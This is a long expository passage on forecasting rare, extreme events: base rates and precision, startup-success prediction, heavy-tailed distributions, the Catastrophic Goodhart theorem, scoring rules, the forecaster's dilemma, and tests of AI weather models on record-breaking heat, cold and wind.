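Every model's precision falls sharply at the real base rate, but it rises as a multiple of the base rate. GPT-4o's precision is 3.2 times the base rate in the sample and would be 3.9 times the real base rate. The multiple is smaller in the sample because precision cannot exceed 100%, so a higher base rate leaves less room for a large multiple.

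For comparison, 5.6% of the companies that leading venture capital firms back at this stage succeed by the same definition. GPT-4o would beat that, though it would miss five in six successful founders. DeepSeek-V3's higher figure is based on only about 24 correct picks. The comparison with investors is loose, because they can choose only among companies that they hear about and that will take their money. The definitions also appear to leave out companies that were sold or listed for modest amounts, which would make the task easier than real investing.

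*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tests whether launch data can predict which companies will raise a Series A, an early round of venture capital, within 18 months. It uses 67,292 launches featured on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products, and keeps the original base rate, with only 528 launches (0.78%) leading to a Series A. On launches held back for testing, the best model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.037. That is 4.7 times the score for guessing, but averaged over all hit rates, only about one alarm in 27 was right. The best of three Gemini models, which received anonymised numbers without product descriptions, scored 0.034.

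The same model had scored 0.126 on the data used to choose it from 144 candidates. That data contained only 53 successes in 6,753 launches, so a model could score highest largely by luck.

Even a natural base rate can change. In the data available for building models, 1.29% of launches from 2020 led to a Series A within 18 months. For launches from 2022, after venture funding had shrunk, the rate was 0.50%. With a constant likelihood ratio of 10, a forecaster's precision would have fallen from 12% to 5%.

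### When false alarms are worth having

Meehl and Rosen's standard treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but one can do much more harm than the other. Peirce recognised this in 1884 and gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of the economic value of weather forecasts. Finley issued 28 correct tornado warnings and 72 false ones. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been more accurate, but it would never have given anyone a chance to take shelter. Acting on Finley's warnings would have been better than ignoring them if a correct warning prevented more than about 2.6 times the loss that a false one caused.

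Vrieze uses invented costs to show that the better decision can depend on the costs of each mistake, even when the risk stays at 1%. If missing the event costs 225 and acting unnecessarily costs 100, the average cost is 2.25 without action and 99 with it, so not acting is better. If those costs are instead 1,000 and 1, the averages are 10 and 0.99, so acting is better.

Low precision also matters less if an alarm only triggers a quick check. The forecaster with a million posts raises about 10,000 alarms. A moderator who spent a minute on each could check them all in 168 hours, and would look at about 112 posts for each large one, compared with 10,000 without the forecaster. If the check also had a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the forecaster's, 81 large posts and 100 ordinary ones would still be flagged, a precision of 45%. But a moderator who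 relied on the same information as the forecaster would tend to make the same mistakes.

People who act on alarms may disagree about how serious a miss is. Ihlamur and colleagues weight precision more heavily than hit rate because analysts have little time and an investor may find a missed company another way. An investor whose returns depend on one or two enormous successes could reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid missing one.

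Spittal and colleagues judge the algorithms for predicting suicide and self-harm too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. In their pooled results, the algorithms missed between 18% and 55% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, so withholding care from everyone labelled low risk would be dangerous. Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm and offering them all effective aftercare, which does not require predicting who is at highest risk.

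## Whether the largest events are easier or harder to single out

As the threshold for a large event rises, precision falls unless the forecaster gets better at telling the largest events from the rest. Two results from the same physics institute in Dresden seem to conflict on whether this improvement happens. In the 2008 result, the largest events are the hardest to predict when sizes follow a power law, but in the 2014 result they are the easiest.

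### Jumps in random numbers

Hallerberg and Kantz (2008), in *When are Extreme Events the better predictable, the larger they are?*, drew 10 million independent random numbers from each of several distributions and tried to predict jumps, cases where the next number exceeds the present one by at least a chosen amount. The present number doesn't affect the next one, but it helps predict a jump because the jump is measured from it, and a low number leaves more room for a rise. The forecaster therefore raises an alarm whenever the present number is low enough.

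They compared hit rates with false-alarm rates, paying most attention to the strictest alarm settings, and used only jump sizes that occurred at least 1,000 times. Under a bell curve, larger jumps were easier to predict. Under a two-sided exponential distribution, size made no significant difference. Under power laws with a = 3 and a = 9, larger jumps were harder to predict.

The difference comes from how a large jump happens. Under a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that a large jump nearly always combines a low start with a high end. A jump of six standard deviations typically starts about three below the average and ends about three above it, so the starting point already looks unusual. Under a power law, a large jump is far more likely to come from a single enormous value, which can follow any starting point.

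The table shows how this affects the AUC, calculated from the same distributions.

| Distribution | AUC for a rise of any size | AUC for a jump so large that it occurs once in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Two-sided exponential | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

On this measure, larger events do become easier to single out under the exponential distribution, though the improvement is smaller than under the bell curve. Under the power law, the improvement clearly collapses on any measure.

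Hallerberg and Kantz concluded that rare, high-impact events in power-law processes "will remain unpredictable", which goes well beyond what they tested. Their power-law result rests on random numbers, one kind of event and a single predictor. They also analysed 12.5 million measurements of air speed in a turbulent jet, but those data matched the results for the bell curve and the exponential, and none followed a power law. In *Precursors of extreme increments*, Hallerberg, Altmann and colleagues had found that larger jumps in real wind-speed records were easier to predict.

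### Hits on four websites

Miotto and Altmann studied the attention received by 16.2 million YouTube videos, 0.8 million Usenet threads, 4.6 million questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and 72,246 papers in the journal PLOS ONE. They grouped the items by something known at publication, such as a video's category, a question's programming language or a paper's number of authors.

For each threshold, they measured the share of each group that passed it, then flagged whole groups in order from the highest share to the lowest. They prove that no other use of the same groups gives a higher hit rate at any given false-alarm rate. Their score, 2 × AUC − 1, therefore measures how informative the groups are, regardless of the forecaster's method. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

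About 6% of the YouTube videos passed 1,000 views within 20 days. Predictions of which videos would do so scored 0.31 when based on category, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.65, but only 0.03 when based on the day of the week. Of the PLOS ONE papers, 1% got at least 7,500 views in two years. Predictions based on the number of authors scored 0.19, and papers with fewer authors were more likely to reach that threshold.

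In all four data sets, the score rose with the threshold. It also rose when Miotto and Altmann grouped items by the attention they had already received instead of by what was known at publication.

One weakness is that the study used the same items to rank the groups and to score the ranking. When only a few items pass a threshold, chance differences between groups can look informative. To guard against this, the study repeatedly shuffled the group labels and reported only scores at least twice the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reported scores, but they are probably still biased upward, most of all at the highest thresholds, where the fewest items pass.

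### Groups with different tails

Miotto and Altmann attribute the rise to differences between the groups' tails. Their estimated tail exponents ranged from 0.50 to 4.36 across subsets of the data.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same minimum, x_min, but one has a = 1.2 and the other a = 1.6. An item in the heavier-tailed group is then

(x / x_min)^0.4

times as likely to exceed x as an item in the other group. This ratio keeps growing with x.

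| Threshold, as a multiple of x_min | Chance of exceeding it, a = 1.2 | Chance of exceeding it, a = 1.6 | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 40 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 16 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 40 | 0.74 |

The AUC comes from knowing only which group an item belongs to. For rare events it is

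AUC = 1/2 + 1/4 × (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' chances of passing the threshold. This follows from Miotto and Altmann's general formula. The version they print for this special case gives only half the improvement over guessing. The AUC cannot rise above 0.75 here, because the forecaster cannot tell items in the same group apart.

Of the items that exceed 1,000 times the minimum, 94% come from the heavier-tailed group, compared with 72% of those that exceed ten times the minimum, so a forecaster can predict much more reliably which group the largest events will come from. But a forecaster who flagged every item in that group would be right only once in 4,000 times at the higher threshold, compared with once in 16 times at the lower one.

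This fall in precision does not depend on how heavy the tails are. Every post that passes 10,000 reshares has also passed 1,000, so in any fixed set of flagged posts, the share that passes 10,000 cannot exceed the share that passes 1,000. A forecaster can flag a different set for each threshold, but in this example the heavier-tailed group is the best choice at every threshold.

If the groups share a tail exponent, the ranking stops improving as the threshold rises. Suppose both have a = 1.4, but one group's items are typically twice as large. Items in that group are 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as likely to exceed any threshold above both minimums, and the AUC levels off at about 0.61.

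### Passing a level

The two studies also cover different kinds of event. Hallerberg and Kantz predicted jumps from the present value, while Miotto and Altmann predicted whether a total would pass a fixed level.

Hallerberg and Kantz studied the second kind of event in a follow-up, *How does the quality of a prediction depend on the magnitude* (2008). They used series in which each value depends partly on the one before, and tried to predict whether the next value would pass a threshold. Crossings of higher thresholds were easier to predict under all three distributions, including the power law.

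The way they built the power-law series made that agreement almost inevitable. They started with a bell-curve series and replaced its largest value with the largest number from a power law, its second-largest with the second-largest, and so on. This changes the sizes of the values but not their order. The top 1% of values therefore occur at the same moments in both series, so a forecaster who ranks moments by the present value gets the same hits and false alarms.

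*Predictability of fat-tailed extremes* (Bódai and Franzke, 2017) includes a model with a built-in heavy tail, in which each value is half the previous value plus a new random shock drawn from a power-law distribution. Events above higher thresholds were harder to predict, until accuracy levelled off.

They did not explain the result, but the level it reaches follows from the fact that an extreme value in a heavy-tailed series nearly always comes from one enormous shock. If the shock came earlier, the series is already very high and the next extreme value is easy to predict. If the shock is new, nothing in the series predicts it. When each value keeps half of the last one and a = 1.4, the easy cases make up 0.5^1.4, or about 38%, of the most extreme values. The other 62% come without warning, and the AUC settles at about 0.69. With bell-curve shocks, it would keep rising towards 1.

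Bódai and Franzke also compared two processes whose values have the same heavy-tailed distribution. In one, power-law shocks are added at each step. In the other, the shocks follow a bell curve but grow in proportion to the series' distance from its lower limit. Crossings of higher thresholds were harder to predict in the first process and easier in the second. Even perfect knowledge of the distribution of event sizes is therefore not enough to tell whether larger events are easier or harder to predict.

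A cruder predictor can also reverse the trend. When Bódai and Franzke told the forecaster only whether the present value was above the median, events above higher thresholds became harder to predict than those above lower ones in the process where they had been easier. From case studies, they conjecture that predictability declines as the threshold rises only when the added shocks have a power-law tail.

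They see no conflict with Miotto and Altmann. In their own model with added shocks, every present value leads to a distribution with the same tail exponent, whereas categories of video can have different exponents.

Most other studies of threshold crossings have found that crossings of higher thresholds are easier to predict. *Predictability of threshold exceedances in dynamical systems* (Bódai, 2014) reports this for a simplified model of the atmosphere, and *Predicting tail events in a RIA-EVT-Copula framework* (2020) reports it for extreme moves in stock indices. These studies judge forecasts by hit rates and false-alarm rates, and the result can differ under other measures. In *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), a study of temperature extremes, the performance of forecasts at very high thresholds depended on the scoring method.

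### Signal plus noise

A theorem from research on training language models makes the pessimistic case precise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a model to maximise an imperfect measure of quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The theorem applies to any outcome that is the sum of a signal V and noise X.

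In forecasting, the signal is the part of an event's size that someone could know beforehand, and the noise is luck. The theorem concerns the average signal among events whose total size is at least t:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

So among the most extreme outcomes, the average signal is no higher than it is among all outcomes. The theorem needs four conditions:

- The signal and the noise are independent.
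- The signal has a finite mean.
- The noise is "subexponential", which means that when two independent draws have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. Power laws and log-normals both qualify.
- The signal's tail is sufficiently lighter than the noise's. Formally, for some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must tend to zero.

If both tails are power laws, the last condition requires the signal's tail exponent to exceed the noise's by more than 1. If the noise has an exponent of a = 1.4, the signal needs one above 2.4. If the gap is positive but smaller than 1, most extreme outcomes come from ordinary signals, but a few come from signals large enough to raise the average signal among those outcomes.

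The proof relies on the fact that when the total passes a very high t, the signal is almost always ordinary and the noise enormous. The alternatives are much less likely. A very low signal is rare and would require even larger noise. Moderately large values of both would require two unlikely things at once. The signal is also much less likely than the noise to supply nearly all of the total, because its tail is lighter. When the signal is ordinary, a small difference in its value hardly matters, because the noise is about as likely to exceed t minus a small number as to exceed t. The signal's distribution among these events is therefore almost the same as among all events.

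Suppose one post has a guaranteed head start of ten reshares over another, and luck adds to each a number of reshares drawn from a power law with a = 1.4 and a minimum of 1. The post with the head start is 2.6 times as likely to pass 20 reshares, but only 1.16 times as likely to pass 100 and 1.01 times as likely to pass 1,000. If luck instead followed a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of ten, the head start would make the post seven times as likely to pass 20 and 110 times as likely to pass 50.

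A second theorem in the paper covers noise like this. If the noise has a tail much thinner than an exponential and the signal has no upper limit, the average signal among extreme outcomes grows without bound.

The effect may appear only far out in the tail. Kwa and colleagues simulated choosing the candidate with the highest total of signal plus noise from up to 65,536 candidates. The signal usually varied more than the noise. When the noise was log-normal or had a moderately heavy power-law tail, choosing from more candidates at first raised the chosen candidate's signal. In most of these simulations, that signal began to decline only once there were between 100 and 1,000 candidates. When the noise had an extremely heavy tail, the chosen candidate's signal was never much above average.

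### Luck that multiplies

The theorem assumes that luck is added to the signal and is independent of it, but popularity often works differently. If luck multiplies the signal and has a tail exponent of a = 1.4, a post with twice the appeal is about 2.6 times (2^1.4) as likely to pass any high threshold. The largest events then still carry information about appeal, but no more than moderately large ones do. This is the earlier case of two groups with the same tail exponent.

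YouTube looks closer to this case. Miotto, Kantz and Altmann (2016), in *Stochastic dynamics and the predictability of big hits in online videos*, followed the daily views of more than 10 million videos. On average, a video gained views each day in proportion to the views it already had, and the random variation around that average grew in roughly the same proportion. The variation was heavy-tailed, with an exponent of about 1.75 from the sixth day on. Ordinary videos therefore became big hits more often than standard growth models predict.

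Luck can also depend on quality in a way that helps the forecaster. In the branching process, a higher R makes cascades more variable as well as larger, so the largest ones come mostly from posts with a high R.

It can also do the opposite. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, only items of middling quality have any noise, so the most extreme outcomes all come from them, even though the noise has a thin tail. Something similar could happen with startups if conventional companies had steady results and eccentric ones either failed or became enormous.

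### When the predictor has the heavier tail

If the predictable part of an event's size has a heavier tail than the part due to luck, the theorem implies that the largest events come mostly from large signals combined with ordinary luck, which helps the forecaster.

For example, take the two exponents from the table. Suppose the response from an author's own followers has a = 1.2, luck adds reshares with a = 1.6, and both have the same minimum. If the threshold is 1,000 times that minimum, the followers' response alone passes it in about one in 4,000 posts, and the lucky reshares alone in about one in 63,000. A forecaster who could predict the followers' response exactly, and raised an alarm whenever it was above the threshold, would catch about 94% of the large events with no false alarms.

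This is much better than the result for two groups, although the exponents are the same. Here the forecaster knows the heavy-tailed quantity itself rather than only which distribution an item came from.

Follower counts might play this role on Twitter, where information about the author predicts far more than the content does. But the advantage depends on the tail of the forecasts, which can be lighter than the tail of the follower counts. Suppose follower counts have a = 1.2, but expected reshares rise only with the square root of followers. The forecasts then have a = 2.4, a lighter tail than that of luck with a = 1.6, so the advantage disappears.

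Even when a forecast based on follower count has a heavy tail, it cannot be used to distinguish between posts by the same author, and the same is true of past success. Follower count also does not help predict cascades larger than the largest account's followers could produce, because these need an unusual amount of onward sharing, which follower count does not predict.

### What to check in a new domain

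A researcher should first decide whether an event means a jump from the present level or the crossing of a fixed level. Even in the same data, the largest events can be easier to single out under one definition and harder under the other.

The next step is to group past cases by the predictor's value and plot, for each group, the share of cases that exceed each size, with both axes logarithmic. If sizes in each group follow a power law, the curves are straight lines. If the lines are parallel, the relative odds stay the same as size increases, and the very largest events are no easier to single out than moderately large ones. If the higher line is also shallower, the gap widens with size and the largest events are easier to single out. If the lines converge, the predictor becomes less useful as size increases.

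To separate a group of events with an exponent of 1.2 from one with an exponent of 1.6 by two standard errors, a researcher needs about 100 events above the minimum size in each group.

For a numerical predictor, the researcher can compare the tail of the forecasts with the tail of the outcomes among cases that had nearly the same forecast, which shows how much luck can contribute. Luck is closer to being multiplied if the spread of those outcomes grows with the forecast, and closer to being added if the spread stays the same. If the spread stays the same and those outcomes have a heavier tail than the forecasts, the theorem gives reason to expect that the predictor will fail for the very largest events, even if it works well for ordinary ones.

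## Why forecasts of extremes are hard to test

A forecast that one post in 1,000 will become large could be wrong by a factor of two without anyone noticing for a long time. Among 1,000 posts, the expected number of large ones is one under the forecast and two if the true rate is 2 in 1,000, but any count from zero to three is plausible under either rate.

With 10,000 posts, the expected numbers are 10 and 20, which are far enough apart to test. A count of 17 or more would occur less than 3% of the time at the lower rate and about 78% of the time at the higher one. By the usual standard, a test should reject a true forecast only 5% of the time and detect a false one 80% of the time. Telling a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ then takes about

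n = (1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.84 × √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent cases, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, n is about 10,000.

To tell a low rate from one twice as high, a researcher needs enough cases to expect about ten events at the lower rate. That means about a million cases for rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, or about 1,000 years of records for a disaster with a yearly chance of either 1% or 2%.

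Clauset and Woodard's forecast for terrorism in 2012–2021 has the same problem. In their middle scenario, the chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11 is 46% under the power law, 31% under the stretched exponential and 19% under the log-normal. Even if every decade matched that scenario, it would take about 20 decades to tell the power law from the log-normal, and about 80 to tell it from the stretched exponential.

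Cases that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. If each news story had 100 posts and either all or none of them became large, 10,000 posts would amount to only 100 independent cases.

### What a score can detect

A common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

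p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best score, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

A forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 2 in 1,000 adds 0.001², or one millionth of a point, to an unavoidable average penalty of about 0.002. On each ordinary post, this forecaster scores three millionths of a point better than one who says 2 in 1,000. On each large post, this forecaster scores about two thousandths worse, so one large post cancels the advantage from about 670 ordinary ones.

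Saying that a 1-in-1,000 event can never happen also worsens the score by only a millionth of a point on average. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes this forecast much more heavily, because the score becomes infinite if the event happens even once.

Proper scores can therefore rank imperfect forecasts differently. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero does better on average than a forecast of 3 in 1,000 under the Brier score, but worse under the logarithmic score. The choice of score also matters in training. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) fine-tuned neural networks with several proper scores and found that the score used for training could change how well the networks did on the other scores.

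Neither score reduces the number of cases needed to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000. With either score, the comparison between two fixed forecasts depends only on how many of the posts became large.

### Judging forecasters after a disaster

People often pay attention to forecasts only after a disaster. An earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people in 2009. After a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

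*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites this case as an example of a wider problem. If people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy because nobody counts the false alarms, and an honest forecaster will usually look worse.

They showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and luck with variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster always forecast the overall average, zero. An "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error.

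| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but it is the smallest of the three forecasters' errors on the largest 5% of outcomes. When luck plays only a small part, the perfect forecaster has the smallest error on the extremes too. Forecasts of size made before an event begins usually have a weak signal, so testing them only on extremes is especially likely to favor a worse forecaster.

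A smaller example shows why even an ideal forecast of the average looks too low on extreme cases. Suppose a minor account makes 100 posts, each equally likely to get 5 or 15 reshares, and a major account makes 100 posts, each equally likely to get 10 or 30. The ideal forecast is 10 reshares for each post from the minor account and 20 for each post from the major account.

Among the posts with more than 12 reshares, about 50 had a forecast of 10 and got 15 reshares, and about 50 had a forecast of 20 and got 30. The outcomes average 22.5 and the forecasts 15, so the forecasts look 7.5 too low. For posts with more than 20 reshares, the shortfall grows to 10. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts, because selecting large outcomes also selects good luck, which nobody could have forecast.

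Under a power law, the shortfall grows without limit as the size threshold rises. If a = 1.4 and the minimum size is 1, the ideal forecast of the average is 3.5, but events above 100 average 350 and events above 1,000 average 3,500.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast instead of outcome. In the example, posts with a forecast of 10 averaged 10 reshares and those with a forecast of 20 averaged 20, so the apparent bias disappears. In Tichy's own example of supermarket sales, grouping by outcome also produces the opposite bias. Any product that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast, because the expected sales of a product on the shelves are always above zero.

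Giving disasters extra weight while still scoring quiet periods causes a milder form of the same problem. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and years with a disaster count ten times as much as other years, a forecaster gets the best average Brier score by forecasting about 9%. Lerch and colleagues cite Gneiting and Ranjan's general result that a proper score stops being proper when multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome.

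### Correct calls and poor records

Judging forecasters by extreme outcomes also affects whom people trust. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme outcome may be a sign of poor judgement. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's university, NYU Stern, extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who takes all the available information into account seldom predicts one. Someone who overreacts to signals predicts them more often, and so is more likely to be right about one.

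To see how strong this effect can be, suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the outcome plus an independent error, which also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast is half the signal, because half of the variance in signals comes from error.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Share of outcomes above 2 forecast as above 2 | Share of forecasts above 2 that come true |
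|---|---|---|---|
| Uses half the signal | 0.5 | 6% | 61% |
| Takes the signal at face value | 1.0 | 64% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster has twice the mean squared error but correctly calls ten times as many extreme outcomes. Anyone who remembered only those successes would pick the less accurate forecaster.

Denrell and Fang report two laboratory experiments consistent with their model. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) discusses the finding that people who make wild but successful bets tend to be remembered for them, though they are the worst predictors on average.

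The field data came from a Wall Street Journal survey of about 50 economists between July 2002 and July 2005. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang defined an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes (six) had the worst overall record, with forecasts that were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

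One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation in the last period and came closest to the actual outcome. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans producer that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A critical post on the finance blog Daily Speculations reports a correlation of 0.53 between success at extreme calls and average forecast error. According to the post, three years of data is not enough, and the measure of success would be linked to larger errors anyway.

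The short period is a serious weakness because all the economists were predicting the same few outcomes. Adding more economists would not have fixed this, and bold forecasters might have done better in years with different surprises. Using percentages may also have exaggerated the results. US short-term interest rates were close to 1% for part of the period, so a forecast only a quarter of a point from the consensus could differ from it by more than 20%.

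The objection about the measure is weaker. A correct extreme call reduces a forecaster's average error, so arithmetic alone does not make the correlation between correct extreme calls and average error positive. But we would expect a positive correlation in almost any group of forecasters who differ mainly in boldness, which is close to what Denrell and Fang argue.

Denrell overstates the evidence when he claims in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". Someone with much better information than everyone else would also depart from the consensus, and only a full record of hits and misses could distinguish that person from someone who overreacts.

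### Scores for the tail

Forecasters can avoid the dilemma by giving a probability for every possible size and accepting a score for every case, including those where nothing happened. The standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no larger than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is no larger than z and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every threshold z. If the forecast is a single number stated with certainty, the CRPS is the absolute error.

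The threshold-weighted version starts the integral at a chosen size r, so it counts only thresholds above r:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ from r to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The score remains proper because the evaluator chooses r beforehand and scores every case, whatever the outcome. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the example of a temperature forecast that follows a bell curve centred on 41°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C, in a place where the record is 40°C. With r set at the record, the score is 1.45 if the temperature reaches 43°C and 0.60 if it reaches only 38°C. The 0.60 is a penalty for a false alarm, which would be missed if only broken records were scored.

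Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their three forecasters, with r set so that 5% of outcomes exceeded it. The extremist scored 0.575, far worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.018. But the unconditional forecaster, who knew nothing about individual cases, scored 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one. The difference between those two was much clearer on the ordinary CRPS, where the unconditional forecaster scored 0.57 and the perfect one 0.46.

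In another simulation, they tested whether different scores could tell a bell curve from a distribution with a heavier tail. When the region of interest was far out in the tail, tests with the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests with tail-weighted scores. The ordinary score also reflects differences in the middle of the distributions, where there were far more data. That would not help with the three curves for terrorist attacks, because they nearly coincide over the range of the data.

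Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper score, two forecasts with different tail exponents can have average scores as close together as one likes. This is because a forecast can match the true distribution up to some very large size and differ completely beyond it. The larger that size, the less the difference affects the score.

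Suppose sizes follow a power law with a = 1.4 and a minimum of 1, and a forecaster gives the correct probabilities up to 1,000 but says no event can be larger. The forecaster's average CRPS would be only about 0.000002 worse than the best possible average, 1.94. The logarithmic score would reveal the mistake as soon as an event exceeded 1,000. But if the forecaster instead used a power law with a = 2.4 above 1,000, the average logarithmic score would be only about 0.00001 worse than the best possible.

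The true distribution still has the best average score, so proper scores remain useful for comparing forecasts as a whole. But a forecast with the wrong tail can get an excellent score. *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) describes a later result showing that taking the maximum of several scores does not help either.

Tail calibration checks whether forecasts agree with outcomes in the tail. Researchers can compare the number of events that exceed a high threshold with the number forecast, and then how far those events exceed it with the forecast sizes. If the forecast tail exponent a is 1.4, about one in 25 of the events that pass 100 should also pass 1,000. A forecaster who predicts too many large events would fail the first comparison.

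Bladt and Øhlenschlæger propose a way to rank forecasts by how well their tails match the outcomes. They divide each of the k largest outcomes by a cut-off, the (k+1)th largest, and score the ratios against the power law that each forecast implies. As the data grow, the cut-off rises, so the comparison moves further into the tail. The exponent with the best logarithmic score is the same as the estimate from the standard formula for fitting a tail exponent.

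The method avoids Brehmer and Strokorb's result by scoring only the tail of the forecast. But its theory assumes that all outcomes are independent draws from one distribution with a power-law tail, so it suits forecasts for a population, such as all insurance claims, better than forecasts for individual events. When Bladt and Øhlenschlæger ranked five models on American car-injury claims, the order changed when they split the claims by one policyholder characteristic, which suggests that claims from different groups of drivers have different tails.

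All of these methods need data. Distinguishing a = 1.4 from a = 1.6 at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 450 events above the threshold, even if sizes above the threshold follow a power law exactly.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weather is unusually well suited to testing forecasts of extremes because forecasters issue predictions for thousands of places every day. It is also an easier case than cascades or wars because temperature is not heavy-tailed. A new heat record is typically a few degrees above the old one at most, while a new record under a power law with a = 1.4 is often at least double the old one.

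AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, so they might fail in conditions outside their training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026), as described by Van Velthoven and colleagues, tested three such models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew as conditions moved further past the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

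Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that this pattern can arise without any such difficulty. Each of the three models gives a single forecast and is trained to minimise squared error, which leads it to predict the average of the possible outcomes. As in the example of the two accounts, such a forecast will be too low on cases chosen for being extreme, and the shortfall will grow as the cases become more extreme.

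They therefore tested four AI systems that produce many possible forecasts for each case: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini. They compared these with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which does the same. The test covered land areas in 2022, two to ten days ahead, using local records for each month from 1979 to 2021. They scored all cases, whether or not a record was broken, mainly with the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS.

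The AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records at almost every lead time and every margin beyond the record. The table gives the range of their improvements in threshold-weighted CRPS. The last column counts only temperatures more than two standard deviations beyond the record, where the standard deviation is that of the monthly extremes at that place from year to year.

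| | At the record, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead | Far beyond the record, 2 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 2–10% | 55–62% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 9–17% | 20–42% |

The results for wind were less consistent. Two days ahead, three systems improved on the physics-based ensemble by 16–19% at the record, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and far beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also worse than the ensemble, by about 5%, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better.

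Much of the improvement for heat came from fewer false alarms. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat far beyond the record about eight times as often as it occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted it about two-thirds as often as it occurred, and its threshold-weighted score was 61% better. But when such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse. An evaluator who looked only at those cases would have preferred the physics-based ensemble, partly because a system that predicts too many extremes has an advantage there.

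Test results also depend on which data represent the actual weather. The main comparison used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which all four AI systems had trained. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead used the starting conditions of ECMWF's own forecasts, the number of wind records rose from 2,971 to 5,838. For heat at the record level, three of the four AI systems now generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble, although most of them still did better for heat far beyond the record.

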